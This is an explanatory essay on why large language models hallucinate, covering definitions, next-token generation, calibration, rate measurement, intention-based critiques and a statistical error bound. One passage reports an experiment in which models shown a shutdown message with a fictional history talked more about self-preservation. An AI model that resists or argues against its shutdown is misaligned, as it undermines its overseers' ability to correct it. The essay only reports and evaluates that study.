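# Why large language models hallucinate: generation without intention, statistical error, and what alignment training changes

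## What counts as a hallucination and how a language model writes a sentence

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer questions, summarise documents and write code, but some of what they produce is false. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the user supplied.

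Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report a typical case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots answered "I don't know".

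Researchers disagree about why language models hallucinate. Some argue that a human speaker intends to communicate something before she chooses her words, whereas a model continues the text it is given without checking anything against the world. Others treat hallucinations as ordinary statistical errors, which training produces and exam-style tests then reward. A third group has found activity inside models that predicts whether an answer will be correct, and asks why the output doesn't always reflect it. All of them are trying to explain the same simple process, but they often use "hallucination" to refer to different errors.

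### False to the source, false to the world

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage in a summary that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. In Liu and colleagues' example, an article reports that an invented company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, but the summary says it exceeded them. Comparing the summary with the article is enough to identify the hallucination.

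Once people began asking models questions without attaching a document, there was no source to contradict, so answers had to be judged against facts about the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates "faithfulness" from "factuality" along these lines. A summary is unfaithful if it places the origin of the Nile in some mountain ranges when the supplied text places it in the Great Lakes region. A model fails on factuality if it claims that building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction, since there is no evidence that the animal existed. The faithfulness category also includes failures to follow instructions, such as answering "What is the capital of France?" when the user wanted the question translated into Spanish, even though the answer contains no false statement.

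The same sentence can be a hallucination by one measure and correct by the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that has a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone who counts hallucinations has to state what serves as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

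*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, whether or not it is true. For example, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 will answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That was false by December 2024, because Paris had since held the Games. The broad definition counts this answer as a hallucination, but *HalluLens* does not, because the answer agrees with the training data. The distinction is useful to developers, because newer data can correct outdated answers, while invented ones need a different fix. It is less useful to readers, who cannot inspect the training data and are misled as much by a falsehood the model copied from the web as by one it made up.

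These disputes have also made a pair of older labels unreliable. Most authors agree that an "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the supplied text. Depending on the author, an "extrinsic" hallucination is a statement that the supplied text can neither confirm nor refute, one that is inconsistent with the training data, or one that contradicts external reality.

### Confidence, and the case for "confabulation"

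The definition also requires that the model present its statement as fact. A model that answers "I don't know" has abstained, not hallucinated. Research papers often ignore this requirement. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported doing so in their own work.

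Many people dislike the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a sensory experience with no external cause, and a language model has no senses. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for incorrect narrative details that the patient does not recognise as incorrect and does not intend as a deception. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, also objects that "hallucination" describes the error as one of perception. United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* adds the political objection that the metaphor shifts blame from the company to the machine. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* limits the comparison with confabulation to outward behaviour, because patient and model both fill gaps with something coherent but do so by quite different mechanisms.

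"Confabulation" is the better term on paper, but researchers have given it incompatible technical meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that a rerun with a different random seed may change them. For example, a model given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for almost the reverse, an error that persists through every rewording and every setting they try. They use "semantic illusion" for an error that the model sometimes replaces with the right answer, as in the sotorasib case. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. "Hallucination" is the worse metaphor, but readers know roughly what it covers.

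### How a model writes

A model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, rather than letter by letter. It may receive the name DEEPSEEK, for instance, as D, EEP, SEE and K. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives this as part of the reason DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds the name contains.

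For any stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The last factor, for example, is the probability of the final token given all the tokens before it.

The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers to lower its average cross-entropy. At each position, this is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the value is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for a token given 0.01. Cross-entropy doesn't measure whether the text is true, so training on a false sentence makes that sentence more probable, just as training on a true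 one does. The model still learns many facts this way. Text about France names its capital again and again, and a model that gave "Paris" a low probability would have a higher cross-entropy each time.

A program builds a sentence from the model's probabilities by choosing one token at a time. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Before drawing, the program usually adjusts the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T, by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. For three candidate tokens, probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent stay the same at T = 1 and become roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Some systems also exclude the least probable tokens before drawing. The program adds the chosen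 token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle, called next-token generation, repeats.

A language model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Huang and colleagues describe base models as "completion machines". A base model given a question may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper. They describe two further stages that turn a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on pairs of instructions and suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate preference model to predict how people rank responses, then train the language model to produce responses that the preference model scores highly.

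Neither instruction training nor preference training has to score truth directly. Raters often prefer true answers, but they may also prefer a fluent wrong answer that they can't check. Training on instructions and preferences alone is ordinary alignment training. In honesty training, the data or the reward depends on whether the answer is true, or on whether the model's stated confidence fits the facts. After either kind of training, the model still writes one token at a time.

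### One birthday, 365 dates

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. They note that the true date is in autumn.

Suppose a model's training text contains many biographies but never mentions Adam Kalai's birthday. After the words "Adam Kalai was born on", the model gives 15 June a probability of 2 percent because of some quirk in the text, and spreads the other 98 percent evenly over the other 364 dates. Suppose too that these probabilities are accurate on average, so that among many obscure people with the same spread, 2 percent were born on the favoured date. Greedy decoding will output the favoured date every time and be wrong for 98 people in 100. Sampling at T = 1 will output a different date on nearly every attempt and be wrong for about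 997 in 1,000. Lowering the temperature makes the answer stable, and a user could easily mistake that stability for knowledge.

In the resulting sentence, "Adam Kalai was born on 15 June," the words before the date are highly probable because biographies are usually worded that way. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the date, where sampling has replaced a distribution over 365 dates with a single one. "Albert Einstein was born on 14 March" has the same grammar and the same flat tone, though the model might assign that date a probability of 99 percent. The tone is the same because encyclopaedias and obituaries state birthdays without giving odds. The probability depends on how much the training text reveals about the particular birthday, and the reader can't infer it from the tone.

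A model can produce a hedge, since "sometime in autumn" and "I don't know" are strings of tokens like any others, and further training can make them more probable. But hedges and dates share the same total probability, and a model that assigns 2 percent to its most probable date may assign much of the remaining 98 percent to other dates rather than to "I don't know".

The probability of a sentence is also not a direct measure of a model's confidence in the answer, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Farquhar and colleagues point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability among them, so a model may look uncertain about the answer when only the wording varies. To correct for this, they sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and measure the spread over the groups.

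### Calibration

A language model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to claims match how often those claims are true. For example, about 70 percent of the claims to which it assigns a 70 percent probability are true. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. It should rain on about seven in ten of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain.

A model can be calibrated without knowing the answer. If it gives each of the 365 dates a 1/365 probability of being someone's birthday, it is perfectly calibrated, but the date it names will almost always be wrong.

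Training with cross-entropy loss pushes a model towards calibration. Suppose that in some type of context, one continuation follows 70 percent of the time and another follows 30 percent. A model that assigns them probabilities of 90 and 10 percent has an average loss of 0.76, while a model that assigns 70 and 30 percent has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. Because overconfidence about the next token increases the loss, pretraining tends to remove it. Kalai and colleagues generalize this argument and use it to derive a lower bound on the errors of base models.

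So far, this discussion has concerned the probabilities inside the model. A chatbot may also write "I am 90 percent sure", generating those words as tokens like any other text. We can check such statements against the facts in the same way, but they may be poorly calibrated even if the model's internal probabilities are well calibrated.

### One set of answers, several rates

Calculating a hallucination rate requires choosing what to divide the number of wrong answers by. Suppose two models take the same 100-question test, and Model A answers every question while Model B abstains on half.

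| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | 60 | 15 |
| Abstained | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 60% | 15% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 23% |

Any percentage in the table could appear in a headline as the "hallucination rate". Wrong answers as a share of all questions measure how often a user will meet a falsehood if she asks questions like these, and this is what "error rate" means unless someone states another denominator. Wrong answers as a share of answers given show how far she can trust an answer she receives. Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly show how often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Model A always does, and Model B does so 15 times in 65.

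That last figure can mislead because it ignores how much a model gets right. A Model C with 90 right answers, 10 wrong ones and no abstentions would score 100 percent on this measure, even though it would beat Model B on the other two, at 10 percent on each, and most users would prefer it.

Some scorers count an abstention as an error. Under that rule, Model A fails on 60 questions and Model B on 65, so Model B ranks lower even though it produces a quarter as many falsehoods. Plain accuracy gives the same ranking, with 40 correct answers for Model A and 35 for Model B.

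The choice of questions matters as much as the arithmetic. Bang and colleagues built one test from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have in their training data, so an ideal model would answer every question. In another test, they ask about things that do not exist, so an ideal model would decline every question. Model B's 50 abstentions would be failures on the Wikipedia test but correct responses on the other.

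## The view that models err because they speak without intention

A person who doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday will usually say so. When asked for it, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. One explanation is that a person starts with a communicative intention, meaning that she knows what she wants to get across, and to whom, before she chooses her words. On this view, called externally driven generation, the supplied text and a random draw trigger a model's words without any such intention.

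Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists have defended versions of this claim since before ChatGPT existed. They differ in the details, but their arguments combine into one:

1. A person who sincerely asserts something has a message she means to get across, and she commits herself to its truth.
2. A language model has no such message. Its next token depends on the text so far, on numbers fixed during training and, usually, on a random draw.
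3. No step in this process compares the finished sentence with the world.
4. True and false sentences therefore come from the same process, and a true one is true because the training made true wording probable.
5. So a model will state falsehoods wherever probable wording and the truth diverge, and will word them as confidently as it words truths.

Random sampling matters less than it seems to. A model using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, still gets nearly every obscure birthday wrong. The argument depends instead on the model having no message to convey and on nothing checking whether its output is true. These two conditions are easy to confuse because in ordinary conversation the person who has something to say is also the person who found out whether it was true. Most of the objections are about which of the two causes the errors.

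### How people get from a thought to a sentence

In *Speaking* (1989), the psycholinguist Willem Levelt described how people turn an intention into speech. Suppose a woman wants to tell a visitor that the station is on the left. In Levelt's model, she first forms a message, which has content but no words yet. She then finds words and grammar to fit the message, works out how they sound, and says them. Throughout, she monitors her speech, both in her head and aloud, so she can stop and correct herself if "right" slips out.

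This supports the claim that human speech begins with a message, but it gives less support to the idea that speakers check what they say against the world. The monitor detects "right" as an error because the word doesn't match what the woman meant. If she wrongly believes that the station is on the left, she will say "left" fluently and notice no mistake. If her directions are reliable, it is because she walked to the station or looked at a map earlier.

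In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice contrasted spots that mean measles with a person who means something by a remark. The spots are evidence of a disease, but nobody uses them to tell anyone anything. On his account, a speaker who means something intends to produce an effect in her hearer, such as a belief, partly by getting him to recognise that intention. A doctor can learn from spots, and a reader can learn from a model's output, without anyone meaning anything in the way a speaker does.

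In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice added a set of maxims that people expect each other to follow when they talk. Under the maxim of quality, a speaker should not say what she believes to be false or what she lacks adequate evidence for. People often break this maxim, but hearers rely on it anyway. When an acquaintance says flatly that Adam Kalai was born on 15 June, we assume she has some reason to think so, because otherwise she would have said "I think" or "maybe". A reader who brings the same assumption to a chatbot will take an unhedged date as a sign that there is evidence for it. If the model has no beliefs and doesn't weigh evidence, it can't follow or break the maxim.

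### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this view of human language to machines. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, its form. They define meaning as the relation between forms and the communicative intentions people use them to express, so understanding a sentence means working back from its form to the intention. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, however much data it sees, because the data don't include the intentions.

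Their best-known illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging telegraph messages. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the underwater cable. He knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he learns to predict B's reply to almost anything. One day he cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well because it only needs to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O has never seen a coconut or a rope. He replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that when A wrote about similar things, and A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A. She has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, but O can't give her any useful help. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language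 model of the time, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

O lacks grounding, a connection between words and the things they are about that goes beyond the words' relations to each other. Bender and Koller point out that children don't learn language from form alone either. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it, and toddlers learn new words from people who attend to the same object as they do.

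The bear example is no longer a good test, since current chatbots can give sensible advice about fending off an animal with a stick. O overheard only two islanders, whereas a model's training text contains many accounts of bears, sticks and improvised weapons. Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more data would help, and replied that people always have new things to talk about, so O would need to memorise infinitely many exchanges. Their reply would hold if models worked by memorising exchanges, but models also handle questions that appear nowhere in their training text.

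Their better answer is that the argument covers only systems trained solely to predict strings of text. They explicitly exempt systems whose training data include further information, such as pictures or labels stating how two passages relate. Today's chatbots have been through instruction and preference training, and many also take images, so the argument no longer clearly applies to them and their success doesn't refute it. Whether such training provides any grounding is a separate dispute.

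The octopus example also explains fewer hallucinations than one might expect. O fails when A needs help with the objects in front of her, but he might do well at trivia. If the islanders had mentioned often enough that Einstein was born on 14 March, O could repeat the date correctly without knowing what a birthday is. Bender and Koller warn against confusing a communicative intention with the truth, since speakers can be mistaken or dishonest. Their paper is about understanding, and it would take a further argument to show that a lack of understanding causes errors such as a wrong birthday.

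### Who supplies the meaning?

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, supplied part of that argument by examining how people read. Readers form a rough picture of the writer and what the writer meant, and they can't easily stop doing so when there is no writer. Bender and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it joins sequences of words according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. The reader supplies some of any coherence she finds in the result, just as A made sense of the octopus's compliment.

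One of the paper's cases shows the harm this habit can cause. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Machine translation turned the post into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The man intended a greeting, but the software did not preserve that intention, and the Hebrew was fluent, so its readers had no sign of the error.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues don't count a company's steering of a model towards a certain style or topic as intention. They suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of its output. This accountability is the commitment from the first step of the argument, and it doesn't depend on any theory of what happens inside a machine. A newspaper that prints a false birthday can be made to correct it. If nobody is accountable for a chatbot's answer, its flat tone implies a commitment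 to the truth that nobody has made.

In a later post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender describes the phrase as one of several attempts to make vivid what language models do when people use them to synthesise text. She has since also called them "synthetic text extruding machines". Other writers think that calling current models stochastic parrots underrates them. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) finds little reason to take a chatbot's claims to be conscious at face value, but holds that today's models are more than stochastic parrots.

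### Bob, BOT and Burundi

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) makes the most careful comparison with a human speaker. In its example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says, "I think it's Burundi." Bob is often wrong about such things, so she also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model. It replies, "Burundi is to the south of Rwanda."

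Both answers are right, but they came about differently. Bob knows that Alice is a person, that she will hear his answer, and that it will affect what she believes. He wants to tell her something she wants to know. If she doubts him, he can look at a map or ask somebody else. BOT has no communicative intention and, in Shanahan's view, doesn't know that it is talking to anyone. The fact that the word "Burundi" tends to follow certain other words is about language, not about where Burundi is.

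Bob says "I think" because he isn't sure, and Alice can infer his uncertainty from it. BOT's sentence has no hedge. Even if it had one, "I think" from a model would be informative only if the model produced it more often when it was likely to be wrong.

Shanahan uses three prompts to show why a language model gives truth no special treatment. A model will complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a sentence about Frodo Baggins's return home with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The first completion is true of the world, the second is true only in a novel, and the third is how the rhyme goes. These differences matter a great deal to the reader, but Shanahan argues that they play no part in predicting the next token.

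Many people object that chatbots have been through much more than pretraining. Shanahan replies that after preference training (RLHF), the model still continues a text with likely words, but now with ones that raters would also approve of. He accepts that this can make answers more accurate and reduce fabrication. If so, a model's error rate can fall while it still has no communicative intention, so the lack of intention can't determine how often it is wrong.

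In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024), Shanahan says he thinks that whether it is appropriate to use words like "belief" depends on the system. The model alone is a passive mathematical function. A simple chatbot at least does something, but it can't walk over to a pot and see whether there is water in it. A system that can retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot comes closer to the creatures for which people invented the word "belief". Shanahan rejects some readers' interpretation that he considers a language model "just" a next-token predictor that could never have beliefs.

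The claim that nothing compares a sentence with the world applies to a model on its own and to a simple chatbot built on one. A chatbot that looks up Adam Kalai's birthday before answering has consulted something outside the model, although it may still misread the page or contradict it. The claim also covers only what the procedure for generating text requires, not what a model may have learned to do while following it. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a model's internal mechanisms, whatever they turn out to be, cannot be sensitive to truth. Researchers who measure activity inside models now dispute this, and others dispute that choosing one token at a time rules out planning.

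Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, offers a milder version of the view. He agrees that models have no direct access to the intentions behind communication and are not inherently concerned with truth. But people wrote the training texts to achieve things, so the texts carry traces of what their writers wanted, which a model picks up indirectly. For Sharoff, this explains both why the output reads as though someone meant it and why developers have to train models further to align them with human purposes. Norelli and Bronstein (2025) go further than any of these authors by defining hallucination itself as a lack of intention.

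### Is it bullshit?

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's theory of bullshit. Frankfurt distinguishes a liar, who pays attention to the truth because he wants to hide it, from a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. For example, a politician is bullshitting when he tells a crowd that they are what makes their town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether this is true.

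Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's output fits this description better than it fits "lie" or "hallucination". Lying requires some concern with the truth, and they think "hallucination" wrongly suggests a system that is trying to report what it sees. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. They suggest more tentatively that it may also produce the hard kind, because its designers built it to seem concerned with truth.

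The theory applies to true outputs as much as to false ones. If ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France, the sentence is still soft bullshit, since it came from the same indifferent process. This makes the term a poor replacement for "hallucination", which people use to pick out the errors. The soft version also drops Frankfurt's requirement that a bullshitter try to deceive us about his enterprise, which he states in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*.

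Several philosophers replied in the same journal, among them Gunkel and Coghlan in 2025. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher 2024) bears most directly on intention. Fisher asks whether a system without a mind can be indifferent to anything. Hicks and colleagues treat indifference as the absence of an attitude, so a mindless system would automatically be indifferent. Fisher grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks a deeper problem remains. On the usual account, which she traces to Grice, a speaker says something only if she has the right intentions. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to spell "hi", but neither has said anything, so neither can be bullshitting. If language models lack intentions, they too seem unable to bullshit.

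Fisher's solution is to define bullshit without referring to a mind. A model bullshits when it makes a statement in response to a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether the statement is true. This definition requires only that the check is missing, so it makes no claim about the model's intentions. I think that is the right choice, because it also lets us change the diagnosis when the system changes.

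In Fisher's own example, from October 2023, she gave ChatGPT a prompt about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. It produced an elaborate story in which Major lost his footing, photographers captured the scene, and he emerged soaked and smiling. When she entered the same prompt in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no documented incident of the kind. Two conversations are slim evidence, and Fisher doesn't know what caused the change, but it seems unlikely that ChatGPT had acquired a communicative intention between them. She concludes that language models can bullshit but don't have to if they have suitable guardrails.

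### People who mean what they say and are wrong

Intention does not protect people from error. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, sometimes confabulate sincerely. Asked about yesterday, a patient who has been in hospital for weeks may describe a day at the office. He has a message, believes it, and wants the doctor to believe it. In Levelt's terms, he finds no fault when he monitors his own speech, because the words match what he meant to say.

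Healthy people can do something similar. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. Participants missed most of the swaps and readily explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

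Marcus gives the defenders' best answer in *Humans versus Machines*. People say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. Language models do none of this. In his view, everything they produce, true or false, comes from one process that reconstructs which words are likely and never checks a fact. Similar mistakes therefore don't show a similar cause. One could add that in Korsakoff patients the normal connection between speech and memory has broken down, and that doctors recognise the disorder because most people's accounts of yesterday are roughly right. A model that invents a birthday, by contrast, is working exactly as it does when it gets Einstein's right.

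This answer works well for the patient but less well for the photographs, where nobody was ill. It also weakens the case that intention explains reliability, because healthy and confabulating witnesses both have communicative intentions. If they differ in whether they have a working connection to memory and perception, then that connection makes the healthy witness reliable.

Machines that are reliable without meaning anything support the same conclusion. A pocket calculator doesn't intend to tell anyone that 17 × 23 is 391, but it gets the answer right every time. Shanahan gives a closer example, the theorem prover, which derives conclusions from premises by fixed rules. It has no more communicative intention than BOT does, but he thinks we can trust it because each step of its computation mirrors a step of valid logic.

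Defenders can reply that engineers built the calculator and the theorem prover to give correct outputs, whereas pretraining only rewards matching the training text. I find that persuasive, but it explains errors by what the training rewards and what the system can check, not by a lack of intention. The lack of intention still helps explain why the errors mislead people, because readers take an unqualified statement to be someone's considered judgment.

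### Which facts will a model get wrong?

A model writes Einstein's birthday and Adam Kalai's by the same process, with no intention behind either date. The view explains well why both sentences sound equally confident. It doesn't explain why one date is right and the other wrong, or why one model might produce four times as many falsehoods as another when both write without intention.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, make the most serious attempt to fill this gap. They call language models "coherence engines", built to produce coherent text whether or not it is true. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they argue that people understand words against a lived background of time, mood, practical concerns and the uses of things, while a model has only relations among tokens. Errors should therefore cluster in sentences that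 depend on that background.

For example, a user might ask a model to explain how Galileo's lessons about the heavens influenced Aristotle. The names and topics appear together in the training text, so the model may write a smooth account of the influence, even though Aristotle died nearly nineteen centuries before Galileo was born. Ackermann and Emanuilov note that the same model can often give both men's dates when asked directly. On their account, the model uses the chronology when the question is about dates but not when it is about ideas.

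That is a real prediction, but they offer little evidence for it. They present seven single outputs from GPT-4, one for each kind of background they think models lack. Only two of the seven prompts are factual questions. GPT-4 answered one by stating that Marie Curie discovered nuclear fission in 1950, sixteen years after her death. It answered the other by placing a flashlight on the shelf with the batteries, although the prompt had put it in a drawer. The other five prompts are story openings. GPT-4 continued one of them, a melancholy scene, with a thought about the gas bill, which was clumsy but not a false statement of fact.

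They also tested twelve models, with ten trials for each of three versions of a message about shutting the model down. Adding a fictional history to the message increased talk of self-preservation in ten of the twelve models. This shows that models pick up themes from the text they are given, which nobody disputes, but not that false statements are concentrated where the theory predicts.

Another problem with Ackermann and Emanuilov's account is how it explains correct answers. They concede that current models are less likely to make the Aristotle mistake, but they attribute this to later training and added tools, which they think mask the defect without removing it. If correct answers count as masking and wrong ones as confirmation, few results could count against the theory. They recognise that the fairest test would use base models without these additions, but their own trials included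 assistants such as GPT-4 and Claude. They also write that the architecture gives a model no way to decline, yet ChatGPT declined to tell the story when Fisher asked about the pond a second time.

Defenders of the view could reply that it can explain why a fluent, confident falsehood is possible at all without predicting each case. They could add that it identifies where to look for errors: wherever probable wording and the truth differ. Finding those places requires knowing how often a fact appears in the training text and how well a model can learn it from that text. Marcus claims that even perfect data would leave some errors, but he does not derive this or estimate how many.

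## The view that hallucinations are statistical errors that tests reward

Language models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, but they often invent one for an obscure person. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, while an obscure person's may appear once or not at all. Kalai and colleagues based a general account of hallucination on this difference in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026.

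They argue that pretraining leaves a model prone to errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for that answer. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, and some of the evidence comes from that company's models.

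### From judging sentences to writing them

Kalai and colleagues start with a task simpler than writing, which they call Is-It-Valid. The task is to label plausible sentences as valid or as errors. Half of the sentences come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are randomly chosen plausible falsehoods. For example, "There are 2 D's in LADDER" is valid, and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is an error.

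A language model can serve as a classifier for this task without further training, because it already gives every sentence a probability. The rule is to label a sentence valid if its probability is above a cut-off, and an error otherwise. The cut-off is one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does badly at this labelling must also write falsehoods:

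err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a sentence the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid sentences that the model mislabels.
- V is the set of valid sentences, which can include "I don't know", and |V| is how many there are.
- E is the set of plausible falsehoods, and |E| is how many there are.
- δ (delta) is the difference between two shares: the share of the model's own sentences that lie above the cut-off, and the share of sentences from the training distribution that do.

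Suppose the training distribution consists of 1,000 equally common sentences, each giving a different person's birthday. Each person has 364 false dates, so there are 364,000 false sentences and the cut-off is 1 in 364,000. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and gives each of those true sentences a probability of 1 in 1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads the same probability evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 1 in 365,000.

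That is just below the cut-off, so the classifier rejects the 200 true sentences along with all the false ones. It mislabels 20 percent of the valid half of the test and none of the other half, which makes err_iiv 0.1. The ratio |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.003. δ is zero, because 80 percent of the model's sentences and 80 percent of the training distribution lie above the cut-off. The bound therefore implies an error rate of at least 19.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 19.9 percent, because a fifth of its sentences are about one of the 200 people and almost all of those give a wrong date.

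The proof uses the same reasoning. A false sentence above the cut-off has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the labelling test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that weight. True sentences below the cut-off take up some share of the training distribution, and a model with a small δ gives about the same share of its own probability to sentences below the cut-off. Little of that probability can go to true sentences, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of no more than 1/|E|. Together they receive at most |V|/|E|, and false sentences receive the rest.

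### Why pretraining keeps δ small

δ measures one kind of miscalibration. Suppose 90 percent of a model's own sentences lie above the cut-off, but only 80 percent of the training distribution does, so that δ is 0.1. Anyone could improve this model by scaling down all the probabilities above the cut-off by a common factor and adjusting the rest so that they still add up to one. The change would lower the cross-entropy, the quantity that pretraining minimises. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the cross-entropy, ignoring its sign, as this scaling begins. At a minimum the slope is zero. Training should therefore end with a small δ, provided that the model is flexible enough to make an adjustment of this sort.

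This is a modest requirement, because a model can have a δ of zero without having learned any facts. A model can also avoid the errors the bound implies by giving up calibration. If the model in the birthday example answered "I don't know" for the 200 people whose birthdays it hadn't learned, it would make no errors. All of its output would then lie above the cut-off, compared with 80 percent of the training distribution, so δ would rise to 0.2. The bound would fall below zero and no longer imply any errors.

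Pretraining discourages a model from saying "I don't know". If the training text always gives a date after "was born on", a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a cross-entropy of 5.9 nats on the date. Moving half of the probability to "I don't know" would raise it to 6.6. According to Kalai and colleagues, adding many abstentions to the training text would not solve the problem either. A calibrated model would learn to abstain about as often as the writers of that text did, even though it has different gaps in its knowledge.

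The assumption of error-free training text is unrealistic, but it strengthens the argument. If a model trained on no falsehoods would still write some, falsehoods on the web can't be the whole explanation for hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when the training text contains false sentences. The bound doesn't measure how much of a real model's error rate comes from copying falsehoods and how much comes from facts it never learned.

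### Facts that appear once

The bound is only useful for facts that a model can't classify, and earlier work had shown how to estimate their number. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is useful when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that makes up whole sentences of this kind will mostly make up false ones. No rule determines what she ate, so a model that hasn't seen the fact can't work it out from the rest of its training text.

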